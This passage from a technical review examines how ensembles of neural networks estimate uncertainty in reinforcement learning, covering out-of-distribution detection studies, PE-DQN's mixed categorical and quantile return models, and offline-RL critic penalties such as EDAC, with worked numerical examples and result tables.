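A year later Sedlmeier and colleagues added the threshold described earlier and measured how well it classified. This time they moved the start and goal gradually. In training, the start lay in the first five columns of the grid and the goal in the last five. Seven further configurations each shifted the start range one column further right and the goal range one column further left, until the two had swapped places. In a second environment, a simulated lander had to reach a pad in the upper left, and five further configurations moved the pad step by step towards the lower right.

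They measured detection with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of OOD inputs that raise an alarm). The highest score they report is 0.903, for heads with random prior functions and p = 0.7 on the lander's most distant configuration. With bootstrapped heads, F1 generally rose with the strength of the change, and adding the prior functions improved it. Concrete dropout gave erratic scores unrelated to the strength of the change, and raising the number of random passes from 40 to 80 helped only somewhat.

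The heads with p = 1.0 give the most direct evidence of what a random start can do, because every head saw all the data. Sedlmeier and colleagues report that the gap in uncertainty between familiar and strongly altered environments grew during training in all the bootstrapped versions, including those with p = 1.0. Resampling was therefore not necessary for a usable signal in these two environments. The researchers also found that the bootstrapped heads' uncertainty was high where the agent's return was low, while dropout showed no clear pattern.

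An F1 score of 0.9 doesn't show that a detector works well in general, because the score depends on how common OOD inputs are. A detector that catches 95% of OOD inputs and raises a false alarm on 16% of familiar ones has an F1 of 0.90 if the two kinds are equally common. If only one input in a hundred is OOD, the same detector scores 0.11. Flagging every input as OOD would score 0.67 if the two kinds were equally common. Sedlmeier and colleagues pooled the samples from 30 consecutive episodes, so the balance depended partly on how long the episodes lasted.

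Low scores on mild changes are just as hard to interpret. In the first altered gridworld, four of the five possible start columns and four of the five possible goal columns also occurred in training. In 64% of episodes, both positions could have come from the training environment, yet every sample was labeled OOD. A detector that flagged only new layouts would have missed most of these samples and scored poorly. Part of the rise in F1 from weak to strong changes therefore comes from how the samples were labeled.

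### Handing control to a safe default

An alarm is useful if the response to it improves the outcome. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this directly for video streaming, where a player must choose the picture quality of each few seconds of video before the network speed is known. Pensieve, a policy trained by deep RL, outperformed a simple rule called Buffer-Based on networks like those in its training data but usually did worse than the rule on other networks. The task was to detect when to switch from Pensieve to the rule.

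Rotman and colleagues compared three triggers. A novelty detector, which used no ensemble, drew a boundary around the network speeds seen in training. A policy ensemble measured disagreement between the action probabilities of five agents, and a value ensemble measured disagreement between five value functions for a single agent's policy. The members of each ensemble differed only in their starting weights. The researchers set the thresholds so that all three triggers gave the same streaming quality on familiar networks, then tested them on 30 pairings of training data with different test data, drawn from two sets of mobile recordings and four artificial datasets.

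All three triggers improved on unguarded Pensieve in their worst, mean and median results. The policy ensemble did worst, with a mean below that of choosing the quality at random. Rotman and colleagues suspect that the five agents had learned different but equally good policies. These disagreed even on familiar networks, so the threshold had to be set too leniently to catch real changes. The value ensemble achieved the best single result, but the novelty detector had a better mean and a better worst case. The novelty detector also trained in under eight seconds, compared with about four hours for one value function and eight hours for one agent.

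These scores are weak evidence about raw disagreement, because the triggers transformed it heavily. At each step the system discarded the two outputs furthest from the average, so if four value functions predict 89 and the fifth predicts 150, the score is zero. It then switched to the safe rule only if the score varied enough over the last five steps, so large but steady disagreement would not have triggered the switch. Streaming quality also measures something different from detection. If Pensieve still works well on a new network, not switching improves streaming quality, but a detection score would count it as a miss.

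### Members that follow different policies

The value ensemble in the streaming study had the advantage that all five members estimated the value of the same policy. Bykovets and colleagues lacked this advantage when they added uncertainty estimates to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used on-policy method that trains a policy network alongside a critic. Their ensemble had four members, each with its own policy and critic, all trained on pooled experience.

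The comparison methods were dropout and Masksembles, which applies a small, fixed set of masks to one network to create members that overlap to an adjustable degree. The OOD states came from altered physics in four simulated robots and from advanced levels of four Atari games. The table gives the average return and the AUROC of the disagreement between value estimates.

| Environment | Return, plain PPO | Return, ensemble | AUROC, ensemble | AUROC, dropout | AUROC, Masksembles |
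|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,057 | 713 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Ant | 5,190 | 989 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Walker2d | 2,959 | 129 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Swimmer | 179 | 26 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Seaquest | 3,899 | 123 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,405 | 210 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Berzerk | 584 | 260 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Space Invaders | 866 | 270 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

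The ensemble hardly learned the tasks, which makes its detection scores hard to interpret. Bykovets and colleagues attribute the detection score of 0.97 on Walker2d to a collapsed policy that visited almost the same few states every time, so that any other state stood out. The comparison also used settings tuned for plain PPO, which may not suit an ensemble.

Detection still failed when the members were trained separately. Bykovets and colleagues trained five agents from different seeds, each with a quarter of the usual experience, and combined them in groups of four. The AUROC of their value disagreement was 0.34 on Walker2d, 0.26 on Swimmer, 0.16 on Ms. Pac-Man and 0.33 on Space Invaders. All four are below chance, so the critics tended to disagree more on familiar states than on OOD ones. The policies also combined poorly. On Swimmer, single members had an average return of 171, but acting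 on their averaged outputs gave a return of 0.4.

The likely reason is that these critics estimated different quantities. Each critic estimates the return of its own agent's policy. If one agent collects 100 from a certain state and another collects 60, both critics can be exactly right, and more data will not remove the difference. The random starts had produced plenty of diversity, but much of it came from differences in the agents' behavior and appeared in familiar states. An ensemble for on-policy RL would need critics that all evaluate the same policy, as in the streaming study.

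Average detection AUROC did rise with the number of ensemble members in a separate search over settings, where Bykovets and colleagues created OOD inputs by adding strong noise to the observations. Returns stagnated or fell slightly as members were added. The researchers consider such noise easier to detect than altered physics or new game levels.

Later evidence on dropout is mixed. In the PPO study, it detected OOD states better than the ensemble in all four Atari games, so its failure in the gridworld does not hold for every agent. But a 2021 benchmark ranked ensembles first, and *Diverse Randomized Value Functions* (2024) reports that groups of five dropout networks could not learn effective policies from fixed datasets. That result is about return, and the paper tentatively attributes it to unreliable uncertainty estimates. Networks that differ only in their random start are still a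 common baseline. *Beyond Penalization* (2026), for example, compares a new detector of unfamiliar actions with dropout and with five networks of identical architecture.

Designers can go further by giving the members different mathematical forms or different inputs. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) hides a different random part of the observation from each member, so when one sensor fails, only the members that rely on it go wrong. In simulated control tasks with shifted, failed or increasingly noisy sensors, these ensembles recovered, while ensembles whose members all saw the full observation did not. The experiment measured control after the fault, not how well either kind of ensemble detected the fault.

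## Return models with different mathematical forms

Ensemble members can also differ in how they represent a prediction. In *Diverse Projection Ensembles for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Zanger and colleagues built projection ensemble DQN (PE-DQN), an agent that learns the return distribution with two kinds of model. They also built versions with only one kind, so mixed and uniform ensembles can be compared directly.

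### Fixed returns or fixed probabilities

An agent that learns return distributions builds its targets much as Q-learning does. It takes the predicted distribution at the next state, multiplies every possible return by γ and adds the reward. For example, if the return from the next state is 0 or 100 with equal probability, the reward is −1 and γ is 0.9, the target distribution gives −1 and 89 a probability of 0.5 each.

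A network with a limited number of outputs cannot represent every possible distribution. The agent therefore replaces the target with a nearby distribution that the network can represent, a step called projection.

A categorical model has a fixed, evenly spaced list of returns and learns a probability for each. If a return falls between two listed values, its probability is split between them, with more going to the closer one. For example, if the list contains 80 and 90, a guaranteed return of 89 becomes a probability of 0.9 on 90 and 0.1 on 80, which keeps the mean at 89. If a return falls beyond either end of the list, its probability goes to the value at that end.

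A quantile model fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. Each of its L outputs has probability 1/L, and output k estimates the return at the level (2k − 1)/(2L). With four outputs the levels are 12.5%, 37.5%, 62.5% and 87.5%, so the coin-toss target above becomes −1, −1, 89 and 89. The training loss penalises underestimates and overestimates unequally. At the 87.5% level, an estimate one point too low adds 0.875 to the loss and an estimate one point too high adds 0.125, so the output settles where 87.5% of the returns lie below it.

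This projection does not always preserve the mean. If an action gives a return of 100 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, all four outputs settle at 0, because even the highest level is below 90%. The model's mean is therefore 0 instead of 10. Ten outputs would represent the distribution exactly, with nine at 0 and one at 100. PE-DQN has 101 outputs for each form.

### Why the two forms might extrapolate differently

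Zanger and colleagues argue that the projection gives a neural network a strong inductive bias, a built-in tendency toward some predictions over others that fit the data equally well. To illustrate this, they trained a categorical and a quantile network on the same points in a regression problem with one input. The two predicted distributions differed visibly where the points were sparse. Zanger adds in his thesis that if all members use the same projection, their shared bias may limit the ensemble's diversity.

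The paper does not derive how the extrapolations should differ, but the output layers suggest one way. A categorical network assigns probabilities to the listed returns, so its mean stays within their range for any input. A quantile network has no such limit. If the list runs from −100 to 100, the quantile network could value an unfamiliar square at 150, while the categorical network could go no higher than 100. The two could still agree on that square, for example if both predicted 95.

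A new output form also does not change which inputs the hidden layers can tell apart. If losing the bridge in the earlier example hardly changes the hidden features, each model predicts nearly the same thing as before, so the distance between the two models hardly changes either. Mixing forms is therefore more promising for shared extrapolation errors than for features the network never learned to use.

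### Comparing whole distributions

PE-DQN measures disagreement as the average 1-Wasserstein distance between members. For an ensemble of K members with return distributions η₁ to η_K, the score is

u(s, a) = 1/(K(K − 1)) · Σ over i ≠ j of W₁(ηᵢ, ηⱼ).

Returns are single numbers, so W₁ can be computed from quantiles alone. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it is the absolute difference between the two distributions' quantiles at the same level, averaged over all levels. If one quantile model outputs 80, 85, 90 and 95 and another outputs 82, 88, 90 and 99, the differences are 2, 3, 0 and 4, and the distance is 2.25.

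The Wasserstein distance between two predicted return distributions is never smaller than the difference between their means, but it can be much larger. Suppose one member predicts a certain return of 50 and another predicts 0 or 100 with equal probability. Both means are 50, so an ensemble of ordinary value networks would show no disagreement, but the Wasserstein distance is 50. This sensitivity can help a detector if unfamiliar inputs change the shape of the predicted distribution before they change its mean. It can also hurt, because members may take longer to agree on rare returns than on the average.

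The score can also be used when all members have the same form. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies the mean pairwise Wasserstein distance to an ensemble of heads that share an encoder. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) measures epistemic uncertainty as the variance between members' quantile estimates, and aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the ensemble's average distribution. The epistemic measure subtracts matching outputs, so it only works when every member has the same form, whereas the Wasserstein distance can compare a list of probabilities with a list of returns.

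### Disagreement that remains on familiar data

Mixing forms can make models disagree even on familiar inputs. Suppose an action always returns 0.5 and both models have trained on it thousands of times. A categorical model whose list contains only 0 and 1 puts half its probability on each, while a quantile model puts all of it on 0.5. Both means are correct, but turning one distribution into the other requires moving all the probability by 0.5. The distance between them is therefore 0.5, and more experience with the action will not reduce it.

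A finer list does reduce it. If neighbouring values are Δ apart and a certain return lies a fraction f of the way from one to the next, the distance between the two models is

2f(1 − f)Δ.

This is zero when the return is on the list and reaches its maximum of Δ/2 halfway between two values.

| Listed returns from 0 to 1 | Spacing | Distance for a certain return of 0.5 | Largest distance for any certain return |
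|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 11 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 101 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.005 |

For returns that may also be random, Zanger and colleagues prove a general upper limit on this floor. Once training has settled, the disagreement between a quantile and a categorical model is at most

4(R_max − R_min) / ((1 − γ)L),

where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest single rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and 101 outputs, returns range from 0 to 100 and the limit is about 4. The limit is looser than it has to be. The proof also allows for disagreement between each model and itself, which is always zero, and leaving that out halves the limit for two models.

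The floor on the models' disagreement harms a detector mainly because it varies from state to state. If it were the same everywhere, a threshold set on familiar data would account for it. For example, 101 listed returns from −100 to 100 are spaced 2 apart, so a familiar move that always returns 90 has a floor of 0, while one that always returns 89 has a floor of 1. If the models disagree by 0.8 on an unfamiliar square, that square scores lower than the second familiar move, and the detector ranks the two in the wrong order.

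Randomness in returns can also raise the baseline distance between the models. Suppose a familiar move returns 90 but has a 0.4% risk of ending in a pit worth −100. The lowest of the quantile model's 101 levels is about 0.5%, so all its outputs converge to 90 and its prediction omits the pit. The categorical model still gives the pit a 0.4% probability. The distance between the two predictions is 0.004 × 190 = 0.76 even though neither model lacks data, so the score here reflects aleatoric uncertainty.

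The range of the list also matters, and Zanger and colleagues set it by hand for each environment. If the list ends at 100 and a familiar state is worth 120, the categorical model stays at 100 and the distance stays at 20. Adding outputs within the same range would not help, so this kind of detector needs a reliable estimate of the possible returns before training starts.

### From one-step disagreement to a bonus

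Both models in PE-DQN train on the same bootstrapped target, an equal mixture of their predictions at the next state. This keeps unfamiliar later states from making the models disagree about familiar ones, but it also hides uncertainty that an agent needs to guide exploration.

Suppose an agent has often moved from square A to B and from B to C, but has never tried the next move from C, which is worth 100. One model estimates the value of that move as 40 and the other as 60. With a reward of −1 for reaching C and γ = 0.9, the shared target at B puts half its probability on 35 and half on 53. Both models can learn this distribution, so apart from the floor they agree at B. Both are wrong, since the correct value is 89. If each model had trained on its own estimate, one would have learned 35 and the other 53, and the difference of 18 would have shown that the value of B was a guess.

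To recover this lost uncertainty, Zanger and colleagues prove an inequality, their Theorem 3. Write D(s, a) for the distance between the current estimate and the distribution at which repeated training would settle, and d(s, a) for the one-step error, the distance between the current estimate and its shared target. Then

D(s, a) ≤ d(s, a) + cγ · E[D(s′, a′)],

where c limits how much the projections can magnify a distance. It has the same structure as the inequality of Kumar and colleagues for value errors. The proof takes a detour through the target. The distance from the estimate to the settled distribution is at most the distance to the target plus the distance from there to the settled distribution. That second part comes only from errors at the next state, which bootstrapping multiplies by γ.

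The inequality suggests treating one-step error as a reward and learning its discounted sum. PE-DQN puts the models' disagreement in place of the error and trains a bonus b towards

b(s, a) = u(s, a) + γ · b(s′, a′).

In the example, u is 0 at A and B and 20 at C. If the episode ends after the move from C, the bonus is 20 at C, 18 at B and 16.2 at A. The agent chooses the action with the highest sum of mean return and weighted bonus, so even at A it has a reason to head for C. The paper motivates this rule with another result, that the estimated mean plus the Wasserstein distance between the estimated and true return distributions is always at least the true value.

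In a detector, the raw disagreement u flags the untried move at C. The bonus would also flag A, which the agent knows well, because the path from A leads somewhere unknown. That could be useful if the agent has to stop before committing to a route, but it would count as a false alarm in a test that labels each input as familiar or OOD.

The theorem gives the bonus less support than it may seem to, because it concerns the distance d from the target, which PE-DQN does not measure. If both models predict 40 where the target is 89, d is 49 but their disagreement is zero, so PE-DQN cannot detect the shared error any more than other ensembles can. The theorem also bounds only the distance to the point where training settles. A separate bound covers the remaining distance to the true returns by dividing the projection error by 1 − cγ, which multiplies the error by 100 when c = 1 and γ = 0.99.

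The constant c causes a further difficulty because the theorem requires a limit on how far each projection can magnify the Wasserstein distance between any two distributions, and the quantile projection has no such limit. If one distribution gives 0 with probability 0.51 and 100 with probability 0.49, and another reverses the two probabilities, the distance between them is 2. A quantile model with a single output, the median, turns the first into 0 and the second into 100, so the distance grows fiftyfold. This factor grows without limit as the probabilities approach one half. With 101 outputs the jump is smaller, because only the middle output moves, but the factor still has no upper limit. As stated, the theorem therefore does not cover the pair of forms in PE-DQN, and the algorithm leaves c out. The case for PE-DQN rests mainly on the experiments. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential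 for Machine Learning Models* (2025) criticizes uncertainty methods in RL more generally, saying that they work in practice but lack theoretical soundness and convergence guarantees.

### Do the forms themselves make a difference?

Zanger and colleagues first tested single models rather than ensembles. They used the deep sea grid, in which the agent falls one row per step, with 50 rows and no rewards. The agent always chose the action with the highest value of some statistic of its predicted return distribution. This leads the agent to new places only if the statistic tends to be high where it has little experience. They tried the first four statistical moments, including the mean and variance, and ran 30 seeds for each combination of statistic and model.

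The form of the model made little difference to how much of the grid the agent explored with the mean, but had a significant effect with the other three moments. Quantile and categorical models trained in the same environment therefore generalise differently in the shape of their predictions. But the experiment did not measure the distance between two such models on the same input, and a difference in average behaviour does not imply a large distance in unvisited places. The experiment also provides no evidence that their means would differ, so a detector that compared only means might gain nothing from using both forms.

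The ablations, versions of the agent with components changed, give better evidence about ensembles. Two versions kept the bonus but used only one form of model, quantile in one and categorical in the other. Both explored markedly less well on deep sea than the mixed ensemble. A third version kept both forms but trained the models independently and used their raw disagreement as the bonus. It also did worse, but it both changed the targets and removed the propagation, so its result does not show which change mattered.

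PE-DQN's advantage over uniform ensembles could also come from its use of a random prior function. PE-DQN added this function to its quantile model with a scale of 20, while the scale for its categorical model was 0. The two members could therefore disagree on an unfamiliar input because only one of them contains a large random function. The paper lists no separate settings for the ablations. If each form kept its own scale, the members of the purely categorical ensemble had no prior functions and differed only in their random initialization, which would put that ensemble at a disadvantage regardless of the merits of the categorical form. The purely quantile ensemble is then the fairer comparison, since each of its members would have had its own random function. PE-DQN still outperformed it, which is the best evidence in the paper that mixing the forms helped.

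Zanger and colleagues found the prior functions crucial to exploration on deep sea in at least one of the other agents, a baseline with a single quantile model. As far as they knew, this baseline had not used prior functions before they added them.

### Four models against twenty

Zanger and colleagues compared PE-DQN with three other methods on the behaviour suite, a collection of 23 tasks in 468 variations designed to test separate abilities of RL agents. The first was an ensemble of bootstrapped value networks with random prior functions. The second, information-directed sampling (IDS), weighed the disagreement of such an ensemble against the noise in the returns, which it estimated with an additional categorical model. The third, decaying left-truncated variance (DLTV), explored with a bonus based on the spread of a single quantile model.

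PE-DQN did best in the exploration category and also improved on the baselines in several others. It used four distributional models in total, against 20 value networks in each of the two ensemble baselines. Those networks were much narrower, however:

| Method | Number of models | Hidden units in each network | Scale of prior functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 20 | 64 + 64 | 5 |
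| IDS | 20, plus 1 categorical | 64 + 64 (categorical: 512) | 20 (categorical: 5) |
| DLTV | 1 quantile | 512 | 20 |
| PE-DQN | 4 | 512 | 20 for quantile, 0 for categorical |

For an input of 2,500 numbers, one for each square of a 50 by 50 grid, four layers of 512 units have 5.12 million input weights, compared with 3.2 million for twenty layers of 64 units. The ensemble with fewer models was therefore larger by this measure. It was also only slightly faster, as one run through the whole suite took about 72 hours with PE-DQN and 80 with IDS on the same hardware. The results show that good exploration does not require twenty members, but they do not separate the effect of diversity from that of network width.

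The tuning probably favoured exploration for every method. Zanger and colleagues chose the settings on two versions of deep sea and on a task in which a car has to climb a hill. On both versions of deep sea, they scored each setting by the number of different state-action pairs the agent visited.

A separate experiment used deep sea grids of up to 100 rows, twice the maximum in the suite. Each agent had 10,000 episodes, and regret was the number of episodes without a reward. PE-DQN's median regret over ten seeds was roughly half that of the baselines, and it grew more slowly with grid size. The comparison with two models of one form is more informative for a detector than this one, because the larger baselines also differed from PE-DQN in network width, prior functions and how they used their uncertainty to explore.

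The last test was the VizDoom maze, where the agent sees only images. Zanger and colleagues made the task harder by starting the agent further from the goal. Of the four methods, only PE-DQN found the goal with all ten seeds in all three versions. The two ensemble baselines had ten members here, and the members of every ensemble, including PE-DQN, shared the layers that extract image features. Two forms can therefore be useful even when they share features, at least for exploration.

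The intermediate starting position was harder for the baselines than the most distant one. Zanger and colleagues attribute this to the way the corridors fork on that part of the map. Success therefore depends on the maze's layout and the order in which the agent tries the corridors, not just on how well it recognises new views.

### From exploration to detection

Zanger and colleagues interpret the VizDoom result as a sign of particularly reliable novelty detection, but they reported no AUROC or false-positive rate for unseen inputs. An agent can explore well using a novelty score that would be poor at detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

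An exploring agent compares the actions available in one state, so if they all have a floor of 1, the floor does not affect the choice. A detector applies one threshold to inputs from different states, so a floor that varies between them causes errors. Exploration also corrects many of its own false alarms, because the agent visits the square wrongly scored as new and learns about it, which lowers the score. PE-DQN reduces the weight of the bonus to zero over the first third of training, so any remaining floor does little harm to exploration in the end, whereas a detector has to keep working after training.

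The paper's closest thing to a detection test is a set of maps of deep sea at different stages of training. For every square, Zanger and colleagues plotted the disagreement beside an inverse visit count, 1/(N + 0.1), where N is the number of times the agent has tried an action there. The inverse count is 10 for an untried action, 0.91 after one attempt and about 0.1 after ten. Each map shows the higher of the two actions' values. As the agent explored, disagreement fell much as the inverse count did. The bonus, however, stayed high at the starting square even after many visits, as it should while distant squares were still unexplored.

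Unlike the return curves, these maps are direct evidence that the score responds to a lack of experience. They cover only the mixed ensemble, so they do not show whether two quantile models would have produced a worse match. They also do not quantify the match. Labelling untried actions as OOD and the others as familiar would allow an AUROC to be calculated for each map, and the same calculation for the uniform ensembles would show what the second form adds. Even then, the unfamiliar inputs would be unvisited squares of the training environment, and a broken sensor or altered gravity could produce very different inputs. Mittag and colleagues caution that ensemble disagreement is a proxy for epistemic uncertainty rather than a comprehensive anomaly score.

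Such a test became easier to run in August 2025, when Zanger, Boehmer and Spaan (2025) released the official implementation as *Code accompanying the paper "Diverse projection ensembles for distributional reinforcement learning"*. A version with equal prior functions in every member would also show whether the gain came from the different mathematical forms or from the unequal prior functions.

In his 2026 thesis, Zanger concludes that architectural differences between ensemble members can improve uncertainty estimates, and that the quality of diversity seems to matter more than the number of members for exploration. His later methods, similarity distillation and the universal value-function method, however, reproduce the variance of a homogeneous ensemble rather than the disagreement between a categorical and a quantile model.

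## Critics that must recognise unseen actions in fixed datasets

An agent that learns offline, from a fixed dataset, encounters unfamiliar inputs during training as well as after deployment. Each critic update requires a value for the action the new policy would take in the next state, but the dataset may contain no similar action. The policy learns to pick the action the critic rates highest, so it favours overrated actions, and the errors in their estimated values spread through the bootstrapped targets, as Kumar and colleagues described.

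Off-policy methods can fail completely when trained on a fixed dataset. In *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, An, Moon and colleagues (2021) trained soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard off-policy method, on D4RL, a collection of recorded runs of simulated robots. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. On recordings of an expert controlling the hopper, a one-legged robot, SAC scored 0.7, while a network trained to copy the recorded actions scored 107.7. SAC failed even though it already has some protection against overestimation, because it uses the lower of two critics' estimates.

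Ensemble methods for this problem usually lower an action's estimated value according to how much the critics' estimates differ, rather than flagging the action as out-of-distribution. This makes the policy less likely to choose actions whose value is uncertain. The size of the penalty takes the place of a detection threshold.

### Turning disagreement into a penalty

One penalty subtracts a multiple of the critics' standard deviation from their mean. Another takes the lowest of the K estimates, and An and colleagues show that the two are closely related. If the estimates are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the expected minimum is approximately

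m − Φ⁻¹((K − π/8) / (K − π/4 + 1)) · σ,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Adding critics therefore strengthens the penalty. Suppose the critics value an unseen action at 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and a recorded action at 80, with a standard deviation of 1:

| Critics | Standard deviations subtracted | Unseen action | Recorded action |
|---|---|---|---|
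| 2 | 0.60 | 94.0 | 79.4 |
| 10 | 1.56 | 84.4 | 78.4 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 77.5 | 77.7 |
| 500 | 3.03 | 69.7 | 77.0 |

With 2 or 10 critics, the policy still prefers the unseen action, and with 50 it only just switches to the recorded one. The penalty grows slowly with the number of critics. By this formula, taking the minimum would require about 19,000 critics to subtract four standard deviations. Subtracting a chosen multiple of the standard deviation directly gives an equally strong penalty with only a handful of critics.

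In every row of the table, the critics' spread is 10 for the unseen action and 1 for the recorded one. Ranking actions by spread would therefore detect the unseen action equally well in every row, apart from the noise of small ensembles, yet the policy's choice changes between rows. A stronger penalty can thus raise the return without improving detection.

### Q-networks that learn similar representations

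A penalty of either kind vanishes if the critics become copies of one another. Sheikh and Bölöni (2020), in *Preventing Value Function Collapse in Ensemble Q-Learning by Maximizing Representation Diversity*, looked for this collapse in agents that still interact with their environment. They studied two variants of DQN, one that builds its targets from the minimum over several Q-networks and one that uses the mean. They compared the networks using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely the pattern of similarities between inputs in one layer matches the pattern in another. A CKA of 1 means a complete match.

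In one run of the minimum version with two networks, on a simple game called Catcher, similarity between the networks was measured every 500 episodes. Returns were relatively high at episodes 500 and 2,000, when similarity was relatively low, and lowest at episodes 1,000 and 3,000, when similarity was highest. These four points from a single run show an association but don't establish which caused the other. A poor policy that keeps visiting the same few states could also make the networks look alike.

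Their remedy adds a term to the loss that rewards inequality between the networks. Four of the five versions borrow measures of income inequality from economics, and all five compare the sizes of the networks' weights. With the Gini coefficient, two networks with norms of 10 and 30 score 0.25, and two with equal norms score 0. This is an indirect way to get different predictions, because networks with different norms can produce the same outputs. In a network of ReLU units, which pass positive inputs on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, doubling all the weights and biases into a hidden layer and halving the weights out of it changes the norm without changing any output.

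The term had some effect on the representations. Without it, the output layers of two trained networks were more than 96% similar in almost every setting, and with it they were around 90% similar. The best version in each game at least doubled the return on Pixelcopter and raised it by at least half on Asterix. Sheikh and Bölöni chose the term's weight by the results in each game, and for these curves they chose the version the same way.

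Trained critics should agree on ordinary inputs, so similarity there is not in itself a fault for detection. In a motivating experiment in the same paper, two networks of different widths learned a sine wave and ended with outputs that were 98% similar, which is what successful training on one curve should produce. The study did not measure agreement on inputs outside the data, which is the kind that harms detection. In another experiment, every network started from the same seed, and the unmodified agents performed about as well as before on two of the three games, so their different random initialisations had evidently contributed little to their returns.

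### Gradients that point the same way

An and colleagues proposed a term that acts directly on the critics' predictions just outside the data. They had found that SAC worked well on D4RL when it took the minimum over many critics, but it sometimes needed hundreds. On the hopper, returns were poor when the critics' gradients with respect to the action were closely aligned, meaning that the critics' values rose fastest when the action changed in nearly the same direction.

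Suppose an action sets the power of two motors, and two critics both value a recorded action at 89. Each critic's value rises by 10 points per unit in its steepest direction. If the two steepest directions are 20 degrees apart, their cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them) is 0.94. If a policy moves one unit in the direction midway between them, it reaches an unseen action that both critics value at 98.8. Because the critics agree, neither the minimum nor the standard deviation penalises the action. Even if the policy moves one unit in the direction where the critics differ most, one predicts 90.7 and the other 87.3.

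At 120 degrees, the critics still agree along the midway direction, but their values rise only to 94. At 180 degrees, any move that raises one critic's value lowers the other's by the same amount, so the minimum can never exceed 89. When the action has two components, two critics always agree along some direction. Pushing their gradients apart shrinks the gain in value from moving that way, to zero at 180 degrees. With a third critic and 120 degrees between each pair, the lowest value drops to 84 or less whichever way the policy moves.

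The general argument has the same steps. Let gⱼ be the gradient of critic j at a recorded action, scaled to length 1, and assume that all critics agree on that action and are linear close to it. A move of length h in direction w changes critic j's value by h times the inner product of w and gⱼ. The variance between critics at the new action is therefore

h² · wᵀ V w,

where V is the covariance matrix of the gradients. The variances along perpendicular directions add up to 1 − |ḡ|², where ḡ is the average gradient, so aligned gradients leave little variance to share out. If the least similar pair has a cosine similarity of 1 − ε, An and colleagues prove that in at least one direction the variance is no more than

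h² · ε · (K − 1) / (K · d),

where d is the number of action components.

Their algorithm, ensemble-diversified actor-critic (EDAC), adds to each critic's loss the average cosine similarity between its gradient and the others', multiplied by a weight η. It computes the gradients only at recorded actions, so it needs no examples of unseen ones. Ideally it would maximise the gradients' variance in the direction where that variance is smallest, but this takes a lot of computation, so it maximises the total variance instead. The total can be at its maximum even when one direction has no variance. For example, if half the gradients point left and half point right, the critics' estimates do not diverge for moves up or down. An and colleagues expect well-spread gradients to cover all directions evenly, but the loss does not enforce this.

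The number of critics also limits the coverage, because K gradients can differ in at most K − 1 independent directions. EDAC used 20 critics on a task where a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom turns a pen. If each degree of freedom has its own action component, then under this linear approximation there were at least five independent directions near each recorded action in which the critics did not disagree.

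### How many critics the term saves

Both versions were tuned separately for each task, with the following numbers of critics:

| Task | Minimum over critics alone | With the gradient term |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10 | 10 |
| Walker2d | 20, or 100 on expert data | 10 |
| Hopper | 200 to 500 | 50 |
| Robot hand, pen | 100 | 20 |
| Robot hand, other tasks | 100 | 50 |

On the 18 datasets for the first three robots, the average scores were nearly equal, at 84.5 without the term and 85.2 with it. The term therefore mainly reduced the number of critics needed and did not raise the return much. On the hopper, it cut memory use from 5.1 to 1.8 gigabytes and the time per 1,000 updates from 44 to 31 seconds.

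The effect of the term itself is clearest at a fixed ensemble size. With 50 critics on the hopper, the scores were:

| Source of the data | η = 0 | η = 1 | η = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 25.3 | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| Half-trained policy | 7.3 | 101.6 | 75.5 |
| Expert | 2.3 | 110.1 | 109.9 |
| Half-trained policy and expert | 46.9 | 110.7 | 109.8 |
| All experience up to half-trained level | 100.9 | 101.0 | 20.6 |
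| All experience of an expert's training | 105.6 | 105.4 | 106.3 |

The half-trained policy had about a third of the expert's performance. The diversity term made a large difference when the data came from one or two finished policies and so covered a narrow range of actions. When the data came from a policy still in training, and was therefore more varied, 50 critics were enough without the term. On data from a random policy the term lowered performance, and EDAC's reported result for that dataset uses η = 0, which makes it a plain ensemble. These differences are too large for a slightly better or worse penalty to explain, but they are differences in return, not direct measurements of how well the critics recognise unseen actions.

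### Targets that share their pessimism

Like most methods of this kind, EDAC trains all its critics on one target computed from their minimum. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) argue in *Why So Pessimistic?* that such a shared target can make values too high, the opposite of its intended effect.

For example, suppose each critic is a linear model that predicts a weighted sum of three input features. Each input represents a state and action together. The dataset holds two transitions, both with a reward of 0. The first goes from (1, 0, 0) to (0, −0.5, 4), and the second from (0, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 20). The third feature is zero in both training inputs, so training never changes its weight, and each critic keeps its own random starting value, drawn with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The discount factor is 0.9, and the lower bound is the mean minus one standard deviation.

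At (0, 0, 20) the critics predict 0 on average with a standard deviation of 20, so the lower bound is −20. The shared target for the second transition is 0.9 × (−20) = −18, and all critics learn a second weight of −18. At (0, −0.5, 4) this weight contributes −0.5 × (−18) = 9 and the random third weight adds a standard deviation of 4, so the lower bound is 9 − 4 = 5. Without pessimism, the critics would have predicted 0 on average there. The penalty on one uncertain input has raised the estimate for another, and the first transition now has a target of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 instead of 0.

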